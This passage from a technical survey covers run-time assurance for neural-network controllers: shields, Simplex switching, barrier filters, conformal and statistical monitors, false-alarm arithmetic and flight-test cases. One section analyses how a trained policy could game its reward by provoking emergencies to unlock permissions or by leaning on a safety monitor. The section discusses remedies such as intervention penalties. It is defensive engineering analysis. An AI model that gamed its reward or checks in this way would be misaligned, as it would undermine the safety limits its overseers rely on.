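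The reward also has no separate penalty for breaking a hard limit. Since nearly every step loses points, a policy could improve its score by ending the episode early, and the shield has to prevent that. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) avoided this incentive in a pendulum task by adding 5 points to each step's reward, which made most rewards positive.

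### Hazards between a network and its monitor

A network and the monitor around it can also fail because of how they interact. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) looked for such hazards in Have Leash, a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation behind a crewed lead aircraft. For each signal between components, they asked when it would be dangerous to send it, not send it, send it at the wrong time or continue it for too long.

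The design has three layers of protection. A run-time assurance filter changes the network's commands only as much as needed to avoid collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. An envelope monitor hands control to a safety pilot if quantities such as angle of attack or load factor pass their limits. The safety pilot can also take over at any time.

During the work, the researchers found that they needed "soft safety constraints", conditions that are desirable but not strictly enforced:

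- Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail.
- Within the same distance, it should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see the other aircraft.
- Between 100 and 300 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second and avoid abrupt manoeuvres.
- It should stay at least 50 feet from the path that the lead flew in the last 60 seconds, to avoid the turbulent exhaust, or jet wash.

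For several of the soft constraints, the danger grows the longer a violation lasts. Passing quickly through jet wash may be harmless, but staying in it can wear the aircraft or cause loss of control. The analysis specifies no maximum time. Training would penalise the network for breaking the soft constraints, and the safety pilot would watch for violations in flight.

The filter does not account for jet wash, so if the network brings the aircraft too close to the lead, the filter may avoid the collision by steering through the exhaust. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the pilot to know that the filter does not enforce the soft constraints. A sharp correction by the filter could also trigger the envelope monitor, so the filter's manoeuvres have to stay within the monitor's limits.

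Other hazards come from missing or late information. If the network stops sending commands, the filter has to work from the last one, or continue the current manoeuvre if it has never received one. The network and the filter need the same clock, since a late command can destabilise the aircraft. Someone may also switch the filter off and then back on when the aircraft is already too close to the lead, and in some states no safe command exists. The design reports the filter's interventions to the crew and the data recorder, but not to the network.

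These findings come from an analysis, not from failures observed in flight. Later hardware tests have covered parts of the problem. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew trained networks on drones that imitated spacecraft, while run-time assurance enforced limits on position and speed. They reported that the algorithms coped with real disturbances. Edwards Air Force Base describes its flights of learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified F-16, as the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems. The X-62A was one of the two candidates for Have Leash. DefenseScoop's *Air Force Test Pilot School* reports that the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights in 2026. The completed intercepts are evidence that such controllers can fly a full-size aircraft, but they do not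 show how the controllers behave at a soft limit.

### How a policy can exploit a permission

A policy trained for performance may use permission to exceed a limit as a way to earn more reward. In a constrained decision process with a budget for average time outside the limit, if the budget restricts the policy at all, the best policy uses all of it. Suppose the budget is one second per flight on average, and one flight in 100 has an emergency that needs 60 seconds outside the limit. Emergencies then use an average of 0.6 seconds per flight. If speed earns reward, the best policy will use the remaining 0.4 seconds to go faster on ordinary flights.

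If a policy is allowed to exceed a limit only in an emergency, it may learn to cause emergencies. For example, a delivery drone might be allowed to overheat its motors when it is about to hit the ground. A normal run scores 100 points. Diving to trigger the permission loses 5 points for the delay, but the extra power then gains 20 by shortening the trip. A policy that dives on every run scores 115 points, and nothing in the reward distinguishes this from good flying.

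No published experiment appears to have measured a policy provoking an emergency to gain a permission. The nearest evidence concerns policies that came to depend on a safety monitor. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on a pendulum task and on two- and three-dimensional spacecraft docking. In the docking tasks, the monitor enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres to 0.2 at the target. In some runs, the agents lost 0.001 points for every step on which the monitor intervened. The table gives results for one training algorithm and one type of monitor.

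| Docking task | Charge for interventions | Success with monitor on | Success with monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two-dimensional | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three-dimensional | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The large drop in the first row probably means many agents had learned to approach too fast and let the monitor slow them down. On the pendulum task, agents succeeded every time with or without the monitor. Whether an agent became dependent on the monitor also varied with the random numbers used in training, so a designer who tests one trained network cannot assume that another will be free of the problem.

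*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives another example, using controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers fixed the waiting time in a pendulum task and trained only the command, the shield intervened on 80.6% of steps. The network and shield together behaved like a conventional controller, with the network contributing little.

These monitors kept the machine inside its limits. But training rewards the combined result of the network and monitor, so unless interventions are penalized, an agent has little reason to avoid situations that the monitor will resolve. Permission to exceed the limits in an emergency could similarly weaken the agent's incentive to avoid emergencies, while also allowing it extra performance.

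### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is a trigger that the policy cannot influence, such as an engine failure confirmed by separate sensors. Many emergencies do not qualify. For example, a machine's distance from an obstacle depends partly on how the controller has been driving or flying it. The designer could refuse the permission when the controller caused the emergency, but the people on board would then suffer for the controller's mistake. It would be safer to grant the permission in every real emergency and, during training, cancel any extra reward earned while it is active. The diving drone would then lose 5 points instead of gaining 15. However, the policy would have less incentive to learn to use the extra power well.

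A high enough penalty for each use also removes the gain. For the drone, any penalty above 15 points makes the dive a net loss. If a crash loses 1,000 points, the policy will still accept a 20-point penalty to avoid a certain crash, but not to remove a 1% risk of one, because removing that risk is worth only 10 points. The penalty therefore prevents some justified uses. A fixed penalty per use also gives the policy no reason to stop early, which a penalty per second would.

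Hamilton and colleagues gave agents a small penalty for relying on the monitor. An agent that relied on it for 300 steps lost 0.3 points, while docking earned 1 point. In the two-dimensional task, the penalty made agents less dependent on the monitor but also lowered their success rate with it on. In the three-dimensional task, the success rate rose to about 90% with or without the monitor. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

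Training with the shield active prepares the policy for the restrictions it will face in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims that a policy trained this way can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a badly designed shield can make the policy too cautious, because the policy never experiences some states. A shield that protects only hard limits also does not stop the policy from exploiting soft ones.

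Hamilton and colleagues tested policies with the monitor off and got the best results from those trained without a monitor and penalised for violations. Training this way is acceptable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. If the training has to take place on a real machine, they recommend using the monitor and penalising the policy each time the monitor intervenes. They also found that a policy's dependence on the monitor varied with the type of monitor. If a policy has become dependent, the operator has to treat the monitor as part of the controller and keep the machine out of service whenever the monitor is not working.

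## Detecting that a limit has been or will be exceeded

Permission to exceed a limit is useful only if a monitor can determine whether the machine has passed a hard limit or soon will, how much of the soft budget it has used, and whether the emergency that justifies the permission is real. The last of these matters as much as the others because false emergencies across a fleet can cancel the benefit of the permission, as the engine calculations showed.

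### Scoring a rule over time

The basic measure is the signed margin, which for an upper limit is the limit minus the current value. It is positive inside the limit and negative outside. Suppose an airliner landing without engines records its speed once a second. Its upper soft limit is 78 metres per second, its hard limit is 83, and it may spend up to 5 seconds between them.

| Time | Speed (m/s) | Hard margin (m/s) | Soft margin (m/s) | Budget left |
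|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 77 | 6 | 1 | 5 s |
| 1 s | 79 | 4 | −1 | 4 s |
| 2 s | 81 | 2 | −3 | 3 s |
| 3 s | 80 | 3 | −2 | 2 s |
| 4 s | 77 | 6 | 1 | 2 s |

The closest reading to the hard limit is 2 metres per second away from it, and the highest reading above the soft limit exceeds it by 3 metres per second. Three readings are above 78 metres per second, and if each counts as one second, 2 seconds of the budget remain.

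Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules about how quantities change over time, such as "the speed always stays at or below 83 metres per second". Each rule has a score, which is positive if the machine meets the rule and negative if it breaks it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives two rules joined by "and" the lower of their two scores, and two joined by "or" the higher. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) treats "always" as a long chain of "and" and "eventually" as a long chain of "or". If the highest speed in a trace is 81, the rule "always at or below 83" therefore scores 2, which means every reading could have been 2 metres per second higher without breaking the rule. "Always at or below 78" scores −3 on the same trace.

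Some limits combine several quantities, such as speed and height. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) scores the machine's state against such a limit by its distance from the edge of the allowed set. The score is positive inside the set and negative outside it.

These scores depend only on the worst moment, not on how long it lasts. An aircraft that spent 30 seconds at 81 metres per second would also score −3. A rule that the speed must return to 78 within 5 seconds would limit the length of each excursion but not their total, so the monitor also needs the budget countdown described earlier and a rule that it never falls below zero. The countdown's score is in seconds, so the designer has to scale it before combining it with a speed margin. The aircraft in this example has 2 of the 5 metres per second between the two limits left, and 2 of its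 5 seconds. Dividing each margin by its full allowance gives a score of 0.4 for both.

Reading the speed only once a second also makes the count uncertain. If the speed changed steadily between readings, the aircraft was above 78 for about 3.2 seconds. But it could have been above 78 for almost four seconds, from just after the first reading until just before the last, so a cautious counter would show only one second left.

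### Sensor error and delay

Suppose each reading can be wrong by up to 1.5 metres per second. The true speed at the peak could then have been 82.5, only 0.5 below the hard limit. The effect on the budget is larger, because only the readings of 80 and 81 are certainly above the soft limit, while even the two readings of 77 could have been 78.5. The aircraft has therefore used between two and five seconds of its budget and may have none left. Random errors partly cancel in a long count, but a sensor that always reads low will cause an undercount every time the speed is near the limit.

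Delay also reduces the margin. If readings arrive 0.2 seconds late, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and a correction takes 0.3 seconds to work, 0.6 seconds may pass before the aircraft responds. If its speed is rising by 2 metres per second each second, it gains 1.2 metres per second in that time, so the monitor has to act at 81.8 metres per second to keep the speed within a limit of 83. Smoothing the readings adds more delay. An average of the last five readings, taken ten times a second, lags a steadily rising speed by 0.2 seconds.

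Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have worked out how much margin the time between checks requires. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, model drones whose main controller is a black box with a bounded speed. In one example, two drones approach each other head-on, and a backup controller moves one of them sideways if they get too close. The main controller may keep flying only while the gap is greater than

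D + 2V × (τ + √(2D/A))

where D is the required separation, V the maximum speed of each drone, A the sideways acceleration and τ the longest time between checks. With D = 50 metres, V = 20 metres per second and A = 4 metres per second squared, moving aside takes 5 seconds. Continuous checking would require a gap of 250 metres. Checking every 0.1 seconds requires 254, and checking once a second requires 290.

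Slagel and colleagues checked their proofs with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The check showed that the proof for another example, in which one drone follows another, needed an upper limit on τ. The required gap in that example should grow as checks become less frequent, but the printed condition makes it shrink slightly, presumably because of a misprint. If the follower closes at up to 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to lose the speed difference, plus 5 more if the monitor checks every half second. The printed formula gives 9.4 metres instead of 15, so an engineer who copied it into a monitor would lose the protection the proof was meant to provide. The examples also use the drones' true positions, so sensor error would require a further margin.

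### From a formula to a working monitor

Translating the formula into software can also introduce errors. In the Copilot language, engineers write a monitor as a formula and generate its code automatically. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) applies a tool that checks whether the generated program behaves as the formula requires. One of the paper's examples is a monitor that keeps a drone clear of other aircraft.

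That monitor's rule covers both present and predicted violations. Two aircraft break the horizontal part if they are closer than a set distance, or if they are on course to pass within that distance in less than a set time. The vertical part is similar, and the monitor reports a violation only if the aircraft break both parts. For example, suppose the horizontal thresholds are 700 metres and 35 seconds. Two aircraft 3,000 metres apart and closing directly at 100 metres per second would meet in 30 seconds, so they break the horizontal part. If one is well above the other and both are flying level, there is no violation. The check on the software cannot establish whether 35 seconds is enough.

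One way to test a rule is to apply it to past accidents. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) does this with the 2006 crash of a Comair airliner that took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. The monitor compares the runway that the air traffic controller authorised by radio with the one the aircraft is on. In the reconstruction, the first alert came at 06:05:18 because the take-off clearance had not named a runway. Six seconds later, the aircraft crossed the line where it should have held short. The wrong-runway alert came at 06:06:16, as the aircraft reached take-off-roll speeds, 19 seconds before impact.

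An alert so early in the roll would probably have left the crew room to stop. But replaying accidents cannot show how often the same rules would produce alerts in normal operations. This matters especially for the first rule, because a clearance that leaves out the runway is usually harmless.

### Predicting a violation

The simplest prediction extends the current trend in a straight line. At two seconds in the speed trace, the aircraft is at 81 m/s and has gained 2 m/s in the last second, so a straight line puts it at the hard limit of 83 m/s one second later. The next reading is 80 m/s, so an alarm based on that prediction would have been false.

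Another approach is to raise an alarm when the machine leaves a set of viable states calculated in advance, like the set in the hypersonic study. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) tests this on a patrolling robot that has to revisit each part of a maze before its information about that part becomes too uncertain. When the patrol failed and the robot loitered in one area, the monitor raised an alarm well before the uncertainty elsewhere became critical. A monitor that checked only the uncertainty threshold reacted once the threshold had already been reached. There were no false alarms, but three trials per configuration is weak evidence, because a monitor that raised a false alarm in 63% of runs would still have a 5% chance of raising none in three trials.

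Conformal prediction starts with any predictor and uses its past errors to calculate how far wrong the next prediction might be. Suppose an engineer runs a speed predictor on N recorded flights, takes one error from each (the true speed minus the predicted speed), and sorts them from smallest to largest. If the acceptable miss rate is ε, the bound is the error in position

k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

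With 99 flights and a miss rate of 10%, the monitor uses the 90th smallest prediction error as its margin. If that error is 1.6 metres per second and the predicted speed is 81, the true speed will be at most 82.6 with at least 90% probability. If the predicted speed is 82, the bound is 83.6, which is above the hard limit, so the monitor raises an alarm. The errors can have any distribution, but a poor predictor produces a wide margin.

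Low miss rates require a lot of data. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 needs at least 999 past errors, because with fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list of errors.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) used the method to warn test pilots in simulation. The pilot pushed the rudder one way for a second and then the other way, in an aircraft whose exact characteristics were unknown. A run became unsafe when the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, and the alert had to come at least 0.25 seconds before that. The monitor predicted the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead and compared it with the nearest safe and unsafe examples. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 50 unsafe runs and tested it on 500 others, where the share of unsafe runs without a timely alert stayed below the chosen limit.

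With 50 unsafe runs, however, that limit cannot be set below about 2%, which is high for an aircraft. The warning time is also short. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react even to an expected signal, so an automatic system could use the alert better than a pilot. A simpler monitor that only predicted the sideways acceleration gave fewer false alarms. Comparing with stored examples is therefore mainly useful when nobody can write the limit as a formula.

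The guarantee assumes that the new flight comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, and it can fail after even a small change. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) calibrated a monitor on simulated drones with a reference speed of 6 and tested it on drones with a reference speed of 5.9. The bound was supposed to hold in 80% of flights, but it held in less than 80% of the slower ones.

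Zhao and colleagues corrected the bound by assuming a maximum shift between the old and new error distributions. The shift is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. With a shift of up to 17.2 percentage points and an acceptable miss rate of 20%, the monitor uses roughly the 97th percentile of past errors instead of the 80th. The corrected bound typically held in more than 80% of the slower flights. But if the assumed shift is as large as the acceptable miss rate, the method gives no finite bound. They also estimated the shift from flights at the new speed, and an operator would not have that data before the conditions change.

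### False alarms

Suppose a monitor checks for an emergency ten times a second, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. The monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it raises a false alarm about every 28 hours. If real emergencies occur once in 10,000 hours, false alarms outnumber them about 360 to 1, so fewer than 3 in 1,000 alarms are real even if the monitor never misses an emergency. A crew would soon stop believing the alarms, and an automatic trigger would let the controller exceed its nominal limits about 360 times without cause for each real emergency.

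Detectors for subtle faults may have false-alarm rates far above one in a million. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes a method for detecting small chips in a drone's propeller blades. Its false-alarm rate was 20.4% when it detected 80% of the damage and 69.4% when it detected 95%. The best of the three other methods had rates of 41.9% and 85.0% at the same detection levels. If the 20.4% applied to whole flights, and one flight in 1,000 had a damaged blade, there would be about 255 false alarms for each correct one. The paper describes the rate as acceptable where a missed fault is worse than a false alarm, which is plausible if the response is a quick look at the propeller. It also reports 93.0% detection of the more severe damage at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

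A common remedy is to raise an alarm only after several readings in a row show a violation. This is less effective when errors are not independent, and they often aren't, because the cause of a false reading, such as ice or a loose connector, is often still there a tenth of a second later. If the errors in the first example were independent, the chance of three false readings in a row would be 10⁻¹⁸, and the monitor would raise a false alarm about once in 3 billion years. If instead one false reading in 100 comes from a fault that lasts for at least three readings, waiting for the third reading reduces false alarms only a hundredfold, to one in about 2,800 hours, which is still 3.6 for each real emergency. It also delays every correct alarm by 0.2 seconds. Waiting for ten readings would delay it by 0.9 seconds and would hardly help against a sensor that stays frozen for an hour.

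Voting between sensors avoids most of this delay. With three sensors, a monitor can discard a single wild value by using the middle reading. If the readings are 80, 81 and 95, the middle one is 81, whereas the average is 85.3 and would falsely indicate that the aircraft had passed its hard limit. The monitor can also count how many sensors show an exceedance. The table assumes that each sensor gives a false alarm in 1% of safe cases and misses 1% of real exceedances, and that the sensors' errors are independent.

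| Sensors that must show the exceedance | False alarms | Missed exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 3% |

If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that affects all three sensors, such as icing, then all three will give a false alarm together in 0.1% of safe cases. No voting rule can remove these shared errors. Requiring all three sensors to agree then gives about a thousand times the false-alarm rate in the table. On the Lufthansa A321, two sensors froze and outvoted the only working one.

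Different kinds of evidence are more useful than extra copies of the same sensor. To confirm that an engine has failed, a monitor can require its torque, gas temperature and shaft speed to fall together, since a broken torque sensor would affect only the torque reading. Requiring this agreement makes sense before permitting the controller to exceed a nominal limit, if doing so adds risk. Near a hard limit, where missing a violation is worse than a false alarm, the designer may prefer to act on any one sensor, provided that the first response is mild.

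Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole run instead of at each check. Their monitor tests a learned risk score, B, which is at least 1 in every unsafe state and should not rise on average while the machine operates. If B does tend to rise, the safety guarantee based on it no longer holds. The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by

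1 + λδ

where δ is the change in B and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α. As long as B does not rise on average, the chance of ever reaching that level during the run is at most α, however often the monitor checks.

With α = 1%, the alarm comes when the evidence reaches 100. If λ is 2 and B rises by 0.05 at every step, the evidence grows by 10% per step and reaches 100 after 49 steps. A single rise of 0.05 followed by an equal fall multiplies the evidence by 0.99, so brief fluctuations have little effect. Cao and colleagues report that, combined with an automatic intervention, the monitor reduced unsafe runs of a learned robot controller and took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step. An alarm means that the safety guarantee has become doubtful, which may happen well before the machine is in danger or when there is no danger at all.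 The bound α does not cover false alarms caused by a faulty sensor that makes B appear to rise. If each run lasts an hour and emergencies come once in 10,000 hours, a false-alarm chance of 1% per run would still allow 100 false alarms for each emergency.

### Monitoring a learned component

Engineers often monitor a neural network because they cannot verify it fully in advance. In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath give three reasons why networks that interpret images are hard to verify: their size, the lack of a formal specification, and their sensitivity to small changes in the environment.

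An early demonstration came from Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, which worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in a US military research programme. A neural network estimated from camera images how far an aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three monitors that estimated the same distance by conventional methods:

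- The preferred monitor added up GPS velocity measurements over time.
- A second monitor found the centreline in camera images with ordinary edge and pattern detection.
- The last resort added up acceleration measurements from the inertial sensors.

Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. After a minute, a constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second puts the GPS estimate 6 metres off, and a constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the inertial estimate 18 metres off. The vision monitor therefore reset the GPS position, and the inertial monitor started from the best estimate available from the other two.

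The system used the monitor with the highest confidence instead of taking a vote, so its safety depended on how well each monitor estimated its own error. A fourth monitor checked whether the network's input resembled its training data. The system used the predicted distance to decide whether to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

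To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. One version learned only from morning images and had to steer at 16:00, and another learned from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in the examples shown, but Cofer reports no detection or false-alarm rates. The network and the vision monitor both relied on camera images, so glare could have affected both at once. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. They could for following a painted line, but recognising a pedestrian or judging whether an oncoming lane is clear is much harder without another network.

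*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, evaluates monitors by how many dangerous images they catch, how many they miss, and how many safe images they wrongly reject. When dangerous images are rare, a monitor can miss them and still have high overall accuracy.

*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes neural-network monitors that estimate from images whether a vehicle has met a safety rule over a recent period. One design estimates current distances and other quantities, stores the estimates, and applies the rule to them. The other estimates the rule's score directly. Conformal prediction then gives a lower bound on the score, and the monitor certifies the vehicle as safe only if that bound is above zero.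 Hoxha and colleagues tested both designs on 567 recorded 8.8-second traffic scenarios from Waymo, using simple overhead images drawn from the recorded positions.

The table shows results for a rule that the vehicles met at 96% of time steps. The 90% guarantee can apply either to a randomly chosen moment or to every moment of a scenario. The last column is calculated from the published rates and is approximate.

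| What the network estimates | Where the 90% guarantee applies | Unsafe steps certified as safe | Safe steps left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule's score | Random moment | 31.9% | 13% |
| Current quantities | Random moment | 10.4% | 26% |
| Rule's score | Whole scenario | 0% | 46% |
| Current quantities | Whole scenario | 0% | 52% |

The first monitor met its 90% guarantee but still certified almost a third of the unsafe steps as safe. Unsafe steps made up only 4% of the total, so missing all of them would have used less than half of the permitted errors. Requirements for a hard limit should therefore specify the miss rate among unsafe steps. With the guarantee for whole scenarios, the monitor had no such misses in the test, but it was uncertain during about half of the safe steps, so a car that slowed down each time would do so for much of an ordinary journey.

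## Taking over from the controller and returning to nominal limits

The right response to an alarm depends on how much time is left. While the limit is still far off, the system can warn a human operator, if someone is watching and has time to react. It can also make the controller's target less demanding, for instance by capping the speed it aims for. A command reference governor does this by changing the target that the controller receives, without directly modifying its output. Closer to the limit, the system can slightly alter the controller's command or, as a last resort, hand control to a backup.

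### The Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance covers the two strongest responses, altering commands and handing over control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a layer between an untrusted main controller and the machine. The layer has to keep the machine inside its limits and, within them, stay as close as possible to the main controller's commands. It makes no assumptions about how the main controller works, so engineers can verify the layer separately. Verification is no harder when the main controller is a large neural network, and engineers don't need to repeat it after retraining the network.

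The oldest form is the Simplex architecture, which consists of a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, u. The monitor predicts the state that u would lead to and checks whether the backup could still keep the machine inside every hard limit from there. Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, give a rule that amounts to

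command sent = u if F(x, u) is in R, otherwise u_b

where x is the current state, F(x, u) the predicted next state, R the recoverable set and u_b the backup's command.

### When a drone has to brake

Suppose a drone flies at speed v towards a boundary that it must not cross. The backup can brake at b, and τ seconds pass between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. The drone covers vτ in that time and then needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the backup must take over no closer to the boundary than

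d = vτ + v²/(2b)

At 10 metres per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres. If the system has already capped the speed at 7 metres per second, the stopping distance is about 7.5 metres, so the backup can take over later.

The formula assumes that the drone's speed stays constant during the delay, but an untrusted controller might accelerate the drone. At 4 metres per second squared, the drone would reach 10.8 metres per second before it started to brake, and the takeover distance would grow to 16.7 metres. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots that accounts for such worst cases. Its monitor hands over control if any sequence of commands could take the robot out of its safe region within the next two checking periods.

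Now suppose that 4 metres per second squared is a soft limit that protects the motors, and that they can briefly deliver 6. At 10 metres per second, the takeover distance falls to 2 + 8.3 = 10.3 metres. The table also gives the speed at which the drone would cross the boundary if the backup took over at a distance calculated for 6 but the motors delivered only 4.

| Speed | Takeover distance, braking at 4 m/s² | Takeover distance, braking at 6 m/s² | Speed at the boundary if only 4 m/s² is available |
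|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.1 m | 3.1 m | 2.9 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 14.5 m | 10.3 m | 5.8 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 54 m | 37.3 m | 11.5 m/s |

A designer who lets only the main controller exceed the soft limit in an emergency withholds that permission from the backup, which needs it most. At 10 metres per second, a backup that must respect the soft limit has to take over 4.2 metres earlier than one that may exceed it, which keeps the main controller out of a strip along the whole boundary.

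But once the takeover distance depends on the extra braking, the drone needs that braking to stop before the boundary. A weak battery, hot motors or a forgotten software limit could hold the braking to 4 metres per second squared. The drone would then cross the boundary at 5.8 metres per second and stop 4.2 metres beyond it.

The designer can instead keep the extra braking in reserve. The backup takes over at 14.5 metres, plans to brake at 4, and uses 6 only if the drone is not slowing as expected. With this reserve, the drone still stops in time if the delay is 0.6 seconds instead of 0.2. The reserve is probably worth more than 4.2 metres of extra room where crossing the boundary could kill someone.

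### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then replaces its command completely. A filter finds the safe command closest to the one the main controller wanted, typically with the control barrier functions described earlier. Leaving out the delay, the drone's barrier value is h = d − v²/(2b), the distance to spare after a full stop. The barrier condition then limits forward acceleration to

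a ≤ b × (αh/v − 1)

where α sets how early the filter intervenes. The table compares the two methods for a drone travelling at 10 metres per second, with b = 4 and α = 1 per second. Negative acceleration means braking.

| Distance to boundary | Switch | Highest acceleration the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | No change | 3 m/s² |
| 22.5 m | No change | 0 |
| 20 m | No change | −1 m/s² |
| 15 m | No change | −3 m/s² |
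| 12.5 m | Backup brakes at 4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

The filter's response is smoother, but it starts slowing the drone 10 metres earlier. With α = 2 it would start at 17.5 metres and brake more abruptly. A filter can also enforce several limits in one calculation, whereas a switch usually handles one or a few. However, the filter needs more computation and a model of how each command changes the barrier value.

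A filter may still need a backup controller. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan tested such a filter on two small quadrotors whose position controller was steering them into a collision. At each step, the filter calculated where the backup could take the aircraft despite disturbances. It then altered the main command just enough that the backup could still reach a known safe region. It sent the backup's command only when it couldn't find such an altered command. The filter ran 100 times a second on a small onboard computer, taking less than five milliseconds to predict the motion and less than one to choose the command.

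Designers can also connect filters in series. In Ravaioli and colleagues' software, each filter corrects the output of the one before it, and the filter with the highest priority comes last. This is a simple way to prioritize hard limits over soft ones, but the last filter may undo an earlier filter's correction.

### The states from which the backup can recover

The size of the recoverable set depends on the backup as well as the machine. A drone whose backup may brake at 6 metres per second squared has a larger recoverable set than an identical drone whose backup may brake at 4.

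The backup also needs to end in a condition it can maintain. A ground vehicle can stop, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers can calculate the whole recoverable set in advance, or the computer can simulate the backup's path from the current state during operation. Simulation works for more complicated machines, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

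Many systems instead simulate the main controller and hand over control when its predicted path enters the forbidden region. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail. If a monitor looks one second ahead, a drone flying towards the boundary at 10 metres per second is only 10 metres away when the monitor first predicts a crossing. The backup needs 12.5 metres to stop the drone at 4 metres per second squared, so it takes over 2.5 metres too late. The paper also shows that looking further ahead does not solve the problem in general, because a crossing can become unavoidable before the monitor predicts it, however far ahead it looks.

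Switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe if the machine starts inside the set. The main controller may act only when its command leads to another state in the set. Otherwise the backup acts, and by definition it also keeps the machine in the set. This holds at every step, so the machine never reaches a forbidden state.

However, this rule can also block the main controller when it would be safe. Suppose a drone's only backup manoeuvre is to climb straight up. The main controller could fly safely under a bridge, but the backup would climb into the bridge if it took over there. All positions under the bridge are therefore outside the recoverable set, and the monitor never lets the drone enter them. Miller and colleagues prove this with a three-state example. The main controller moves safely back and forth between the first and second states, but the backup would lead from the second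 state to failure. Under the rule, the backup runs at every step, even though the main controller alone would be safe forever.

The main controller is harmless here only because the example specifies that it will fly the drone out from under the bridge. An engineer who doesn't trust the controller cannot know this in advance, so caution that looks excessive may be unavoidable. Improving the backup is often a better remedy, for example by letting it continue straight ahead until the drone is clear of the bridge.

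Miller and colleagues instead trained a neural network to decide when to switch. It earned a point for each step under the main controller and lost a large number for reaching a forbidden state. They prove that with a penalty of

1 / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

the best switching rule never reaches a forbidden state if safe switching is possible at all. Here n is the number of states, which they replaced in the experiments with the number of steps in a run, and γ is the discount on future points. With γ = 0.995, the penalty is about 424 points for a run of 150 steps and 1,485 for one of 400.

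The trained network caused no violations in simulated cruise control and formation flying, even from starting positions not included in its training. It often used the main controller over 50% more than look-ahead methods did, though one of those methods used it more in two of the five scenarios. Only the cruise-control comparison used the true recoverable set. The proof covers only the best possible switching rule, which training may not find.

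### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The F-16s had carried the system for less than two years.

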